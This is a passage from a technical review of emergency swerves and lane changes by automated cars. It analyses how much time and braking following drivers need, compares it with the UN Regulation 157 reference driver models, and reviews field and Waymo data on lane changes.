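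Their simplified steering model seems a smaller problem. When they compared it with a more detailed model that includes tyre forces, the swerving distances differed by 0.7 to 7.7 per cent under the same comfort limits.

The proof does not cover traffic already in the next lane. De Iaco and colleagues assume a free lane or shoulder beside the car, and their "universal" safety concerns vehicles following one another. In the motorway scene, the left-hand lane is not free, because the new follower is 35 metres back and the RSS values used earlier would require 168 metres. The car would need to check that lane separately before it could count on swerving.

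An automated car that follows too closely to stop by braking relies on the next lane staying free, so it would need to keep checking that lane for as long as it stayed that close. If a faster car draws level there, neither braking nor swerving is safe, even though the automated car has only kept its position. On a busy motorway, it is safer to leave enough distance to stop by braking alone.

### Adding a swerve to the UN reference models

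Regulators also have to decide which crashes an automated car should have avoided. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the two models of a careful and competent driver in UN Regulation 157, both of which avoid collisions only by braking. Engineers run a model through many variations of three situations, in which a vehicle cuts in, the traffic ahead suddenly slows, or a vehicle ahead leaves the lane. The automated system should be at least as good at preventing collisions in these situations as the modelled driver.

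Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026, *IEEE Access*) added an evasive lane change to one of the models and studied how well the extended model handled the regulation's critical scenarios. They found that it sets a more demanding standard, especially when the two vehicles' speeds are far apart, as the distance formulas would predict, since braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed.

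A rough calculation shows how the standard could change. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² among the settings of the Fuzzy Safety Model, one of the two UN models. At 30 m/s, a driver with those values needs about 98 metres to stop for a stationary van. A driver with the same reaction time who makes the 1.73-second swerve described above needs about 74 metres. If the van comes into view at 85 metres, the crash is unavoidable by braking alone but avoidable by swerving. At 15 m/s, the driver needs 30 metres to stop and 37 to swerve, so allowing for a swerve does not make any more crashes avoidable.

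A swerve also gives little warning. A car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² crosses the lane marking in 0.65 seconds, but the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react.

Dona and colleagues' abstract does not mention a vehicle in the target lane. If their model assumes that lane is empty, a regulator could fault an automated car for braking and hitting the van at reduced speed, even though swerving would have put it in front of a much faster car. A fair standard would have to count a swerve as available only when the target lane has room for it.

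An earlier study, *Towards Bi-Dimensional driver models for automated driving system safety requirements* (2023), tested whether a simple model of an evasive lane change is accurate enough for this purpose. The model limits how quickly the sideways acceleration can change. The study compared its minimum lane-change times with those from more detailed vehicle models. The simple model ignores the limit on steering angle at low speed and the effect of the car's inertia at high speed. The low-speed error matters little because stopping is still the better response at those speeds. At high speed, where a swerve is most useful, the study recommends a cautious value for the maximum sideways acceleration.

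It is also uncertain how often a careful human driver would swerve. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises a 1994 survey by Adams and Place, which found that drivers tend to brake even when steering, with or without braking, would avoid the obstacle better. Drivers were more inclined to steer at higher speeds and shorter distances. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), drivers faced a stationary obstacle after the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes, much as the old follower does. About half braked and half steered, and these proportions did not vary significantly with speed.

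The two findings disagree about speed. The 2025 study also modelled the drivers' decisions and found that drivers typically took 1.25 to 1.5 seconds to decide. At 90 km/h, a car covers 31 to 38 metres in that time. A driver who first saw the van at 45 metres would not have enough room to brake or swerve, whereas a car with an automated system that responded in a few tenths of a second could still lose most of its speed.

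### Weighing the obstacle against the vehicle behind

A planner that considers only the obstacle will tend to overvalue a swerve. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) reports simulations in which a car predicted another vehicle's lane change and responded about 2.5 seconds earlier than it would have otherwise. Early braking cut the car's peak deceleration by 31.5 per cent, and moving aside cut it by 91.0 per cent. A large difference is expected, because a car that steers around a hazard hardly needs to brake. The measurements cover only the ride in that car, so they leave out the discomfort shifted to another driver who has to brake to make room. The study recommends choosing between the two responses according to the surrounding traffic and the space available.

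Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, put the vehicle behind into the calculation directly. In their scenario, a road user suddenly blocks the lane and the automated car must move into a lane that contains one other vehicle. The planner draws an ellipse around that vehicle and calculates:

$$h=\left(\frac{\Delta x}{r_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta y}{r_y}\right)^2-1$$

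Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the two vehicles, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ set the size of the ellipse. The value of $h$ is positive when the automated car is outside the ellipse. The planner accepts only steering and braking that satisfy $\dot h \geq -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha(h)$ falls to zero as $h$ does. The closer the car gets to the edge of the ellipse, the more slowly it must approach, so it never crosses. A similar condition keeps it away from the obstacle ahead.

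The planner applies this test to the current positions and to the most dangerous moment it predicts in the next short period. The prediction includes the other driver's response. When the automated car's expected path comes close enough to the other driver's lane position, this driver, in the model, treats it as the vehicle ahead and brakes according to the IDM, the same car-following model that MOBIL uses. Quan and colleagues argue that a planner that predicts a constant speed for the other vehicle will reject swerves that would be safe, because it leaves out the space that opens when the driver brakes.

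In the motorway scene, the planner's swerve is safe only if the new follower's driver responds promptly. If that driver reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s², the two cars come no closer than about 8 metres. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 3 m/s.

Using the IDM to predict the follower's response adds a further risk, because the model tends to overstate how hard drivers brake after a cut-in. In MOBIL, this error makes a car less likely to change lanes, since it exaggerates the harm to the new follower. But if an emergency planner relies on the follower braking, the error could make the car more likely to swerve by exaggerating how much space will open.

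Quan and colleagues allow for such errors. A second version of their planner runs the prediction for several types of driver, who differ in how readily they yield and how hard they brake. It also compares the other vehicle's measured speed with the prediction and corrects the estimate during the manoeuvre. The correction starts from zero each time the driver is predicted to begin reacting, so the planner initially relies on an assumed limit to the error. This initial period is a large part of a manoeuvre that lasts less than two seconds. The scenario also includes only one other vehicle, which stays in its lane, so it does not show whether drivers behind that vehicle might have to brake too.

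Driver-assistance systems can also swerve. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Baars and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature that detects an imminent collision and guides the car along an evasive path with the steering, the brakes or both. According to the paper, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, recommends this feature for new cars. Tolksdorf (2026) tested evasive steering around pedestrians in the real world and found that it could avoid collisions that emergency braking does not prevent. The system tested accounts for uncertainty about a pedestrian's position and future path when it selects the least risky manoeuvre.

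Avoiding a pedestrian may take a much smaller movement than passing a van. A shift of 0.8 metres at 4 m/s² takes 0.89 seconds, and above about 45 km/h it needs less distance than braking to a stop at 7 m/s². A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side can make this shift without touching the marking, so the follower in the next lane would not have to respond. Small swerves within the lane offer much of the benefit of evasive steering at little risk to the traffic behind, so a planner should try them before crossing the line.

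### When the occupant takes over

At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat can brake or grab the wheel halfway through a swerve. Britten and Hankey studied this for Safe-D, a US university research programme, in *Human Factors of Driving Automation* (2023). The peer-reviewed account is *Do you trust me?* (2023).

The 36 participants spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to switch between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, but an experimenter in the back seat was steering it. The car then followed another vehicle on a test track at about 20 m/s until a cardboard box came into view. For half the participants the car braked, and for the other half it swerved into the left lane, both at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²).

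Of the 34 people with usable video, two intervened, one in each group. Among the 18 in the swerve group, 27 per cent reached for the steering wheel and 22 per cent for the brake pedal. Twelve of the 34 had been looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre, and none of them intervened.

One of the 18 participants intervened, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 27 per cent. The participants also knew that an experimenter in the back had a second set of controls, so they may have trusted the experimenter as much as the car. Simulator studies cited in *Do you trust me?* found higher intervention rates. Becker and colleagues (2022) reported that 15.7 to 25.5 per cent of drivers intervened when the system braked critically for a vehicle cutting in. Karakaya and Bengler (2021) found that more than half intervened during minimum-risk manoeuvres.

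The test was also much gentler than a real emergency. According to the journal article, the manoeuvre began about 78 metres from the box, but the project report gives 60 metres. The longer distance fits the other data better, because a car braking at 0.3 g from 20 m/s needs 68 metres to stop, and the experimenters aimed to stop about 9 metres short of the box. By the UN's definition, a collision would have been imminent only within about 40 metres of the box. The study shows how people respond to a brisk avoidance manoeuvre with plenty of room. A swerve at 4 m/s² with a van 45 metres ahead could alarm them far more.

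No vehicle on the track was approaching from behind in the left lane. A driver there would have had to deal with more than a cut-in, because the car braked at up to 0.27 g on average in the swerve trials and the experimenter stopped it in that lane after passing the box.

The driver who intervened during the swerve braked 2.3 seconds after it began and did not steer until the car had finished changing lanes, so the car's path hardly changed. The driver who intervened while the car was braking steered around the box into the next lane before stopping, perhaps copying the vehicle ahead. This had no consequences on the empty track, but on a motorway it would have turned a stop in the starting lane into a late cut-in, and any check the system had made of the traffic behind would no longer have protected the vehicle now following.

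## How much time and space the following driver needs

A car that swerves at 4 m/s² reaches the lane marking in 0.65 seconds, usually before the driver behind in the next lane has touched the brake. Whether that driver can still avoid a collision depends on how much road is left and how soon they brake.

A sudden lane change gives the driver behind less time to respond. It may also change that driver's reaction time, which is the delay between the hazard becoming visible and the driver starting to brake or steer. Surprise could lengthen that delay, and an obvious threat could shorten it. People often confuse the two effects because a driver who brakes too late may have reacted slowly, or may have reacted at a normal speed but had too little time.

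### How hard the follower has to brake

Suppose both vehicles hold their speed until the follower reacts. During a reaction time $t$, the gap $g$ shrinks by $\Delta v\,t$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. The follower then has to lose the whole closing speed within the distance that remains. Braking at a rate $a$ takes a distance of $\Delta v^2/2a$, so the rate the follower needs is:

$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(g-\Delta v\,t)}$$

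With a 20-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who reacts in 0.4 seconds has to brake at 3.1 m/s². A driver who takes 1.0 second needs 5.0 m/s². One who takes 1.4 seconds needs 8.3 m/s², close to the limit for many cars on a dry road, and one who takes 2.0 seconds uses up the whole gap before starting to brake.

If the lane-changer brakes at $a_L$ from the moment the gap is measured, the closing speed rises while the follower is still reacting. The follower then has to match that braking as well as lose the extra speed:

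$$a=a_L+\frac{(\Delta v+a_L t)^2}{2\left(g-\Delta v\,t-\tfrac{1}{2}a_L t^2\right)}$$

This holds as long as the lane-changer is still moving when the two speeds match. The table gives the results of both formulas for the 20-metre gap and for the 35-metre gap in the motorway scene, both with a closing speed of 10 m/s.

| Reaction time | 20 m, lane-changer holds its speed | 20 m, lane-changer brakes at 2 m/s² | 35 m, lane-changer holds its speed | 35 m, lane-changer brakes at 2 m/s² |
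|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 3.1 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 8.3 m/s² | 22.3 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | Collision | Collision | 3.3 m/s² | 10.9 m/s² |

Moderate braking by the lane-changer can turn a manageable cut-in into an unavoidable crash, because the following driver may then need to brake at 22 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. The real requirements are somewhat higher than the table shows, because braking force takes time to build up and the formulas leave no gap between the vehicles once their speeds match.

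Rearranging the first formula gives the longest reaction time that the follower can afford:

$$t_{\max}=\frac{g}{\Delta v}-\frac{\Delta v}{2a}$$

If the following car can brake at 7 m/s², its driver must start braking within 1.3 seconds to avoid a collision with the 20-metre gap, or within 2.8 seconds with the 35-metre gap. These times depend only on the vehicles and the road, not on what the driver does.

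### What the driver can see

The indicator could be the earliest cue, but it often comes late. Olleja's doctoral thesis at Chalmers, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), reports on 1,073 lane changes on Gothenburg's urban motorway in which the driver signalled first. Drivers typically began to move soon after signalling and rarely gave enough warning. Signalling was worse in the near-crashes that Fitch and colleagues studied. In the 47 cases with usable video in which another vehicle cut in on a study participant, the other driver signalled in 20, and in only ten of those before starting to move. In those ten, the signal came on about a second before the movement.

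It is hard to tell at first whether a vehicle drifting sideways is changing lanes, because vehicles also wander within their lanes. In 90 per cent of the ordinary driving that Olleja describes, they moved sideways at no more than 0.17 m/s. A threshold of 0.15 m/s identified lane changes most accurately, but still produced some false alarms. A car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² reaches that speed after 0.15 seconds, having moved about a centimetre. A good sensor might detect this movement, but a driver 35 metres behind could hardly notice it.

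The third cue is the growing image of the car ahead, which researchers call looming. Each second, the image grows by a fraction of roughly $\Delta v/g$, the inverse of the time to collision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 29 per cent a second at 35 metres and 50 per cent a second at 20 metres. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the image does not grow, however short the gap. A slower car in the next lane also looms as the following driver catches up, so they need the sideways movement to tell a cut-in from ordinary overtaking.

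### Why a single reaction time misleads

None of these cues helps a driver who is looking elsewhere. With a 20-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who reacts in one second needs to brake at 5.0 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the same driver is looking away for the first 0.4 seconds after the hazard appears, the braking needed rises to 8.3 m/s².

Drivers choose when to look away. In the car-following data that Olleja analysed, they seldom did so when the time to collision was below about three to five seconds, and they shortened their longest glances off the road when following closely. At a time gap of 0.7 seconds, the shorter glances cut their estimated crash risk by about a quarter, but the risk was still much higher than at longer gaps.

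These habits may protect a driver less well against a cut-in. The new follower's lane may have been clear when the driver looked away, so a glance that suited an open road can end with a car 20 metres ahead. (The glance data cover steady following and gradual approaches, so this is an inference.)

The time the following driver needs also depends on what they expect. A driver who has already seen a broken-down van ahead may expect the automated car to pull out, and may ease off the accelerator as soon as it starts to drift. If a lorry hides the van, the driver may mistake the same drift for ordinary wandering.

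Surprise-based models are meant to capture this. In these models, the driver has expectations about what the other vehicle is likely to do and begins to respond when an observation doesn't match them. In the NIEON model, which researchers at Waymo published in 2024, the moment of surprise depends on the context and the driver's experience. The model assumes that the driver is always looking at the conflict, which no real driver can do. Olleja also points out that it accounts for surprise but not urgency. For example, a car two lanes away may do something surprising that requires no braking.

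Evidence-accumulation models deal with urgency. The driver gathers evidence over time and brakes once the total reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\int_0^{t}\left[c(s)-e(s)\right]ds=\theta$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the cue the driver observes, such as looming, and $e$ is the strength the driver expected. The stronger the cue, the faster the total grows. According to Olleja, such models have matched human behaviour better than models in which the driver reacts as soon as a single cue crosses a threshold.

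Suppose the cue is the inverse of the time to collision, the driver expects no looming, and the threshold is 0.4. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver brakes after 1.15 seconds if the gap starts at 35 metres and after 0.66 seconds if it starts at 20 metres. The closer cut-in leaves less time, but it also makes this driver react faster, and the driver needs to brake at 3.7 m/s². An engineer who applied the 1.15 seconds to both gaps would calculate 5.9 m/s² for the closer one.

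### Measured responses to cut-ins

Fitch and colleagues measured brake reaction times in 49 near-crashes in which another vehicle moved into the recorded driver's lane. They timed each reaction from the other vehicle's first movement. Drivers took 1.1 seconds on average when it moved left into their lane and 1.7 seconds when it moved right, with individual times ranging from 0.1 to 4.9 seconds. The other vehicle took about 1.4 seconds to cross into the lane, so many drivers were only starting to brake as it arrived.

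Nearly all of these drivers were looking ahead, which may be why they avoided a crash. Among the 12 who only braked, peak deceleration averaged nearly 0.6 g (5.7 m/s²). Another 33 braked and steered. In three of the 49 events, the driver nearly hit a vehicle on the other side while avoiding the one that had cut in, so a cut-in can also endanger a vehicle beside the new follower.

These figures describe reaction time in sudden cut-ins, but they do not show whether suddenness changed it, because the analysis did not compare fast drifts with slow ones. The thesis by Purushothaman and Manjunath did, using 89 safety-critical lane changes, mostly by lorries. Following drivers took about 2.1 seconds to brake after the first sideways movement. (The thesis gives 1.75 seconds because it averages six vehicle types equally, although 55 of the 85 cases with a braking time involved one type, the five-axle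 lorry.)

The faster the lorry drifted, the sooner the driver behind braked. For a follower whose speed has not changed, the fitted equation is:

$$t_{\text{brake}}=0.95+0.72\,T-0.29\,T B$$

$T$ is the time in seconds from the first sideways movement until the front wheel touches the marking. $B$ is 1 if the lane-changer signalled before it moved and 0 if it did not. Applied to the planned lane change and the swerve described earlier, the equation gives:

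| Lane change | First movement to marking | First movement to braking | Marking to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, with signal | 1.30 s | 1.51 s | 0.21 s |
| Planned, no signal | 1.30 s | 1.89 s | 0.59 s |
| Swerve, no signal | 0.65 s | 1.42 s | 0.77 s |

When neither manoeuvre is signalled, a swerve gives the following driver 0.65 seconds less warning than an ordinary lane change, but the driver reacts 0.47 seconds sooner. The net loss is only 0.18 seconds, or 1.8 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Compared with a signalled lane change, the loss is 0.56 seconds. If the gap is 20 metres when the car reaches the lane marking, losing 0.56 seconds at the same closing speed raises the braking needed from 2.8 to 4.1 m/s².

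The equation is a rough guide, particularly for cars, because it comes from critical events with heavy vehicles. Both times start at the first movement, which Purushothaman and Manjunath judged by eye from video. If they marked it late in some cases, both times would be too short in those cases, and drift and braking would appear more closely linked than they were.

The effect of the indicator is less certain still. It was not statistically significant in the first two versions of the equation, but was in the third. Fitch and colleagues found no consistent difference either. Drivers braked 0.2 seconds sooner for signalling vehicles that moved left, but 0.3 seconds later for those that moved right. An indicator that comes on only as the vehicle starts to move may add little to what the following driver can already see.

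In the lorry cases, neither the distance nor the time to collision at the lorry's first movement explained when drivers braked, another result that does not fit easily with the looming account. One possible reason is that the lorry was still in the next lane at that moment, so its growing image did not yet signal a threat. Every case was also critical, which may have left too little variation to detect an effect.

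In all of these recordings, a human drove the vehicle that cut in, so the recordings cannot show whether people react differently to an automated one. Drivers who recognise an automated car and distrust it might watch it closely and brake sooner. Those who expect it to be cautious might take longer to believe that it is pulling out. A direct test would repeat the same movement, gap and signal with a car that looks automated and one that does not.

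### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

The two modelled drivers in UN Regulation 157 reduce all this variation to rules, in quite different ways.

In the competent and careful driver model, the simulated driver does not react to a neighbouring vehicle that stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane. Once the vehicle leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

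A car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² leaves the zone after 0.87 seconds, so the modelled driver can start braking 2.02 seconds after the car first moves sideways. At 4 m/s², the driver can start braking after 1.58 seconds. Swerving across a full 3.5-metre lane at that rate takes 1.87 seconds, so the swerve is nearly over before the modelled driver brakes.

The two-second rule also fails at high closing speeds. Above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), a driver who waits until the time to collision falls to two seconds cannot avoid the crash by braking at 7.6 m/s². Closing speeds this high could occur when a car pulls out of a slow queue in front of fast traffic.

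The Fuzzy Safety Model projects the paths of both vehicles and brakes according to the degree of danger. "Fuzzy" means that a situation can be partly unsafe. The model calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for a lack of defensive margin and one for an imminent crash. While the imminent-crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the defensive score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². If a crash is imminent, braking can reach 6 m/s².

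In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) proposed this model because the alternatives either did nothing or braked fully. They argued that a defensive driver slows gently before an emergency develops. They found that anticipating in this way reduces the number of unpreventable situations, and that their model classified real traffic situations better than three others, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Because they were testing their own model, an independent comparison is worth looking for.

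### Testing the reference drivers against real ones

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) made such a comparison in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, using 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteer drivers. In each near-crash, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the recorded driver braked.

The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video, removed the following driver's braking and kept that car at constant speed from the point where the braking had begun. They then applied each model's braking instead, while the other vehicle repeated its original path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

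| | Real drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | – | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked while the other vehicle was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The competent and careful driver model crashed in three events that real drivers had survived, all with a fast sideways movement. Its delay after the vehicle leaves the central zone is the same however quickly that vehicle moves, whereas the drivers in the lorry study braked sooner when the drift was faster. (In the four events where the model never braked, no crash followed.)

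The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver did. In one, it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues note that when Mattas and colleagues applied the model to everyday motorway traffic, it also often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

Both errors matter because regulators use the models to help decide which crashes an automated system should have prevented. If a model brakes too late, regulators could excuse a system for a crash that an attentive person would have avoided. If it brakes at every small drift, they could hold a system responsible for a crash that no person could have prevented, because the model had already slowed down for an insignificant movement.

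The comparison puts the late-braking model at a disadvantage because Olleja and colleagues used only near-crashes, in which the real drivers had all avoided crashing. The test could therefore reveal crashes that a model would add, but none that it would have prevented. They also excluded events in which distraction contributed or the driver steered instead of braking. This selection suits a benchmark for careful driving, but it means the three crashes do not show that the model is worse than an average driver. They recommend using both crashes and near-crashes in future tests.

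One possible fix is to start timing the driver's response when the vehicle's sideways speed passes a threshold. With the 0.15 m/s threshold from Olleja's thesis, the model would detect a drift at 1 m/s² about 0.7 seconds sooner than it does now, when the vehicle must first leave the central zone. It would also respond to more harmless wandering, so it would need some measure of urgency to determine when to brake.

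### When the new follower is automated

A computer can apply the brakes faster than a person, but this helps little if it responds only to a late sign of the lane change. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues simulated two kinds of automated follower in *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (2020). The reactive kind responds only when the middle of the other vehicle crosses the lane marking. The predictive kind responds when the lane change begins, and can slow down earlier for a vehicle approaching on a slip road.

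In a 3.5-metre lane, a car that accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² takes 1.87 seconds to bring its centre to the lane marking. The reactive follower would therefore start braking at almost the same moment as the human driver in the equation above, who takes 1.89 seconds without a signal. If the gap was 35 metres when the car began to move sideways, and was closing at 10 m/s, the reactive follower would need to brake at 3.1 m/s², compared with 1.4 m/s² for a follower that responded at once. In a swerve at 4 m/s², the reactive follower would start braking after 0.94 seconds, about half a second before the human driver.

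Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues simulated a two-lane motorway with a 300-metre merging lane, where human-driven vehicles joined in front of automated ones. They raised the automated share of main-road traffic in steps from zero to 90 per cent. The estimated risk peaked about halfway through the lane change when the follower was reactive, just before it began to respond, but stayed low throughout when the follower was predictive. More drivers also abandoned their merge as the share of reactive followers grew, while this hardly ever happened with predictive followers.

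A further run isolated the timing of the response by giving every vehicle the same car-following model, the IDM. With a busy slip road, the reactive version produced an average of 411 conflicts, compared with six in the predictive version. A conflict meant that two vehicles passed the same point less than half a second apart. Drivers abandoned 149 lane changes in the reactive version and none in the predictive version.

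The advantage would probably be smaller on a real road. The simulated sensors were close to ideal, and lane changes are easy to predict in a merging lane because every vehicle in it has to move over. An automated follower would have much less information for predicting that a car would swerve around a van its sensors could not detect. Conflicts in the main simulations increased with the share of automated vehicles of either kind, although predictive ones produced fewer. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues attribute the increase to the gentler acceleration of automated vehicles, which shortened the time between one vehicle and the next.

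Adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, often reacts only once the gap has suddenly dropped, and may then brake hard. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the system's behaviour during cut-ins often frightened drivers into taking back control. With such a system, the new follower's response depends on when the system detects the cut-in and how soon the driver decides that its braking is not enough.

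## What automated lane changes have done to following vehicles in tests and traffic data

Two field studies have measured how automated lane changes affect the drivers behind, and their results seem to conflict. On an interstate near Nashville, a driver-assistance system pulled into such a short gap that the driver behind had to brake hard. On American city streets, drivers held a steadier speed behind lane-changing automated cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, than behind human drivers changing lanes.

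### Five driver-assistance systems on Interstate 24

In autumn 2024, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University spent a week driving six cars with Level 2 systems along four miles of Interstate 24 in ordinary traffic. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each car carried a safety driver, at least one passenger taking notes, satellite positioning and three cameras. One system would not change lanes on that stretch of road, but the other five did when the driver asked. Car D could also suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, and car E could start one by itself.

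The week's data contained 692 lane changes, some made by the systems and some by the safety drivers. Each system moved sideways in almost the same way every time, whatever the car's forward speed. Car D completed a lane change in about five seconds, while the others took seven or more.

The table uses the curves that Mattas and colleagues fitted to each system's sideways speed. These curves include the slow start and finish of the movement, which makes the durations slightly longer. The times in the last column are for a tyre that starts 0.85 metres from the lane marking. They are counted from when the car's sideways speed reaches 0.15 m/s, the speed at which Olleja could best tell a lane change from ordinary wandering.

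| Car | Highest sideways speed | Whole movement | Noticeable drift to lane marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 m/s | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| B | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| C | 0.91 m/s | 8.0 s | 1.7 s |
| D | 1.34 m/s | 5.6 s | 1.3 s |
| E | 0.87 m/s | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |

Car D therefore gives the driver behind only about half a second less warning than the others, although its whole lane change is several seconds shorter. Nobody in the test cars complained about the speed of the lane change, but they did not experience it from the vehicle behind.

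When the safety drivers changed lanes by hand, they took longer on average than the automated systems but reached higher sideways speeds than every system except car D's. Their driving probably looks smoother in this comparison than it was, because the researchers' filter removed manual lane changes that a driver made in stages while negotiating for space.

### The gaps the systems accepted

To see how much room the systems left, the team had one car change lanes while another of the six drove close by in the target lane. Across the week's experiments, 161 lane changes, including manual ones, had an instrumented car less than 100 metres behind. Only cars A, B and C had enough cases to analyse.

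All three systems and the human drivers started some lane changes when the following vehicle was closer than the critical distance in UN Regulation 171, which allows the follower 1.4 seconds to react before braking at 3 m/s². Car C kept to the distance most often. None of the cars had to meet this requirement, because the United States does not apply the regulation.

The drivers behind braked less than that comparison would suggest, and less than the Fuzzy Safety Model predicted. Mattas and colleagues attribute this to drivers' known habit of tolerating a short gap for a while after a cut-in to avoid braking sharply. Still, even car C often made the follower slow down, and in dense traffic mild braking can start a wave.

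In one much worse lane change, Car A's system moved in so close that the model rated the cut-in as hard, and the driver behind braked at more than 3 m/s². People in the cars involved called it unsafe. The team did not try to reproduce it because other people were using the road.

The fast system, car D, cannot explain this because it was not in the safety analysis. Car A took about eight seconds to change lanes, but the move was sudden for the driver behind because it left little space.

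One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if the systems had made all 161 lane changes, the true share of hard ones could be anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 30. The team also placed some followers close on purpose, which would make hard cases more common than in normal driving. But the followers were colleagues with good reason to expect a lane change, so they may have reacted sooner than strangers would.

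Mattas and colleagues argue that such lane changes presumably happen on other roads too, because the system behaves so consistently. This goes further than their data, which measure consistency in how the car moves sideways. A system can repeat the same movement every time and still misjudge the gap occasionally. The event could also have happened because car A's sensors missed the follower once.

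The safety driver had also requested the lane change partly to see what the system would do, whereas an ordinary driver who had checked the mirror might not have requested it.

### Waymo's cars on city streets

*Exploring Discretionary Lane-changing Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Waymo Open Dataset* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares voluntary lane changes by automated cars and human drivers on city streets. Waymo publishes 20-second recordings of its Level 4 cars and the traffic around them. The researchers reviewed 28,358 of these by hand, about 157 hours of driving, and found 180 voluntary lane changes by Waymo's cars and 178 by human drivers. They then measured how much the new following vehicle's movements varied during each one.

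In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance if followers behaved the same way behind both.

| New follower's behaviour | Behind Waymo's cars | Behind human drivers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | 0.85 m/s | 1.05 m/s | 0.046 |
| Variation in acceleration | 0.38 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² | 0.5 |
| Variation in rate of turning | 1.00° per second | 1.16° per second | 0.04 |
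| Speed changed by more than 20% | 43% of followers | 50% of followers | 0.17 |

Followers kept a steadier speed and a straighter course behind Waymo's cars, but the evidence that they accelerated or braked less is weak. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated lane changes lead to gentler acceleration, but they found no significant difference in how much acceleration varied. They reported no test for the last row, so the 0.17 comes from a standard comparison of two proportions.

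The study also did not match the two groups for traffic or gap size. The vehicles behind Waymo's cars may have driven more steadily because Waymo's cars chose longer gaps, which would be a real benefit of how they drive, or only because the streets were quieter.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025), a larger study of Waymo's recordings, reports less favourable results. Software found 7,636 lane changes, 533 of them by Waymo's cars, and a clustering algorithm sorted the lane-changers into two groups. The gentler group moved sideways more slowly and took an average of 4.6 seconds to change lanes, compared with 3.6 seconds for the other group. It included 69.0 per cent of Waymo's cars and 57.9 per cent of the human drivers.

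The algorithm also sorted the followers into groups. One group slowed by an average of 5 m/s, with braking that peaked at about 3 m/s². In the study, 32 per cent of human followers behind a Waymo car fell into this group, compared with 25 per cent behind another human driver. Chung and colleagues call these followers "cooperative" because they made room, but the higher share behind Waymo cars could also mean that those cars forced more drivers to brake.

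Neither interpretation is reliable, because a driver who slows by 5 m/s on a city street may be stopping for a red light, and the algorithm cannot distinguish that from making room. The sample also differs from that of Wen and colleagues, who kept only voluntary lane changes. Chung and colleagues present their work as a method and warn against drawing conclusions from this dataset.

### Estimating crash risk without crashes

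Wen and colleagues also estimated that a Waymo car's lane change had half the crash risk of a human driver's. They had no crashes to count, so they used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for predicting rare events from less extreme ones. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

The calculation starts with the gap time, which is the interval between the moment the lane-changer should finish and the moment the follower should reach the same piece of road. At zero or below, both vehicles would be there at once. The researchers took the smallest gap time in each lane change and reversed its sign, so that the most dangerous cases had the highest values. They then fitted this distribution:

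$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

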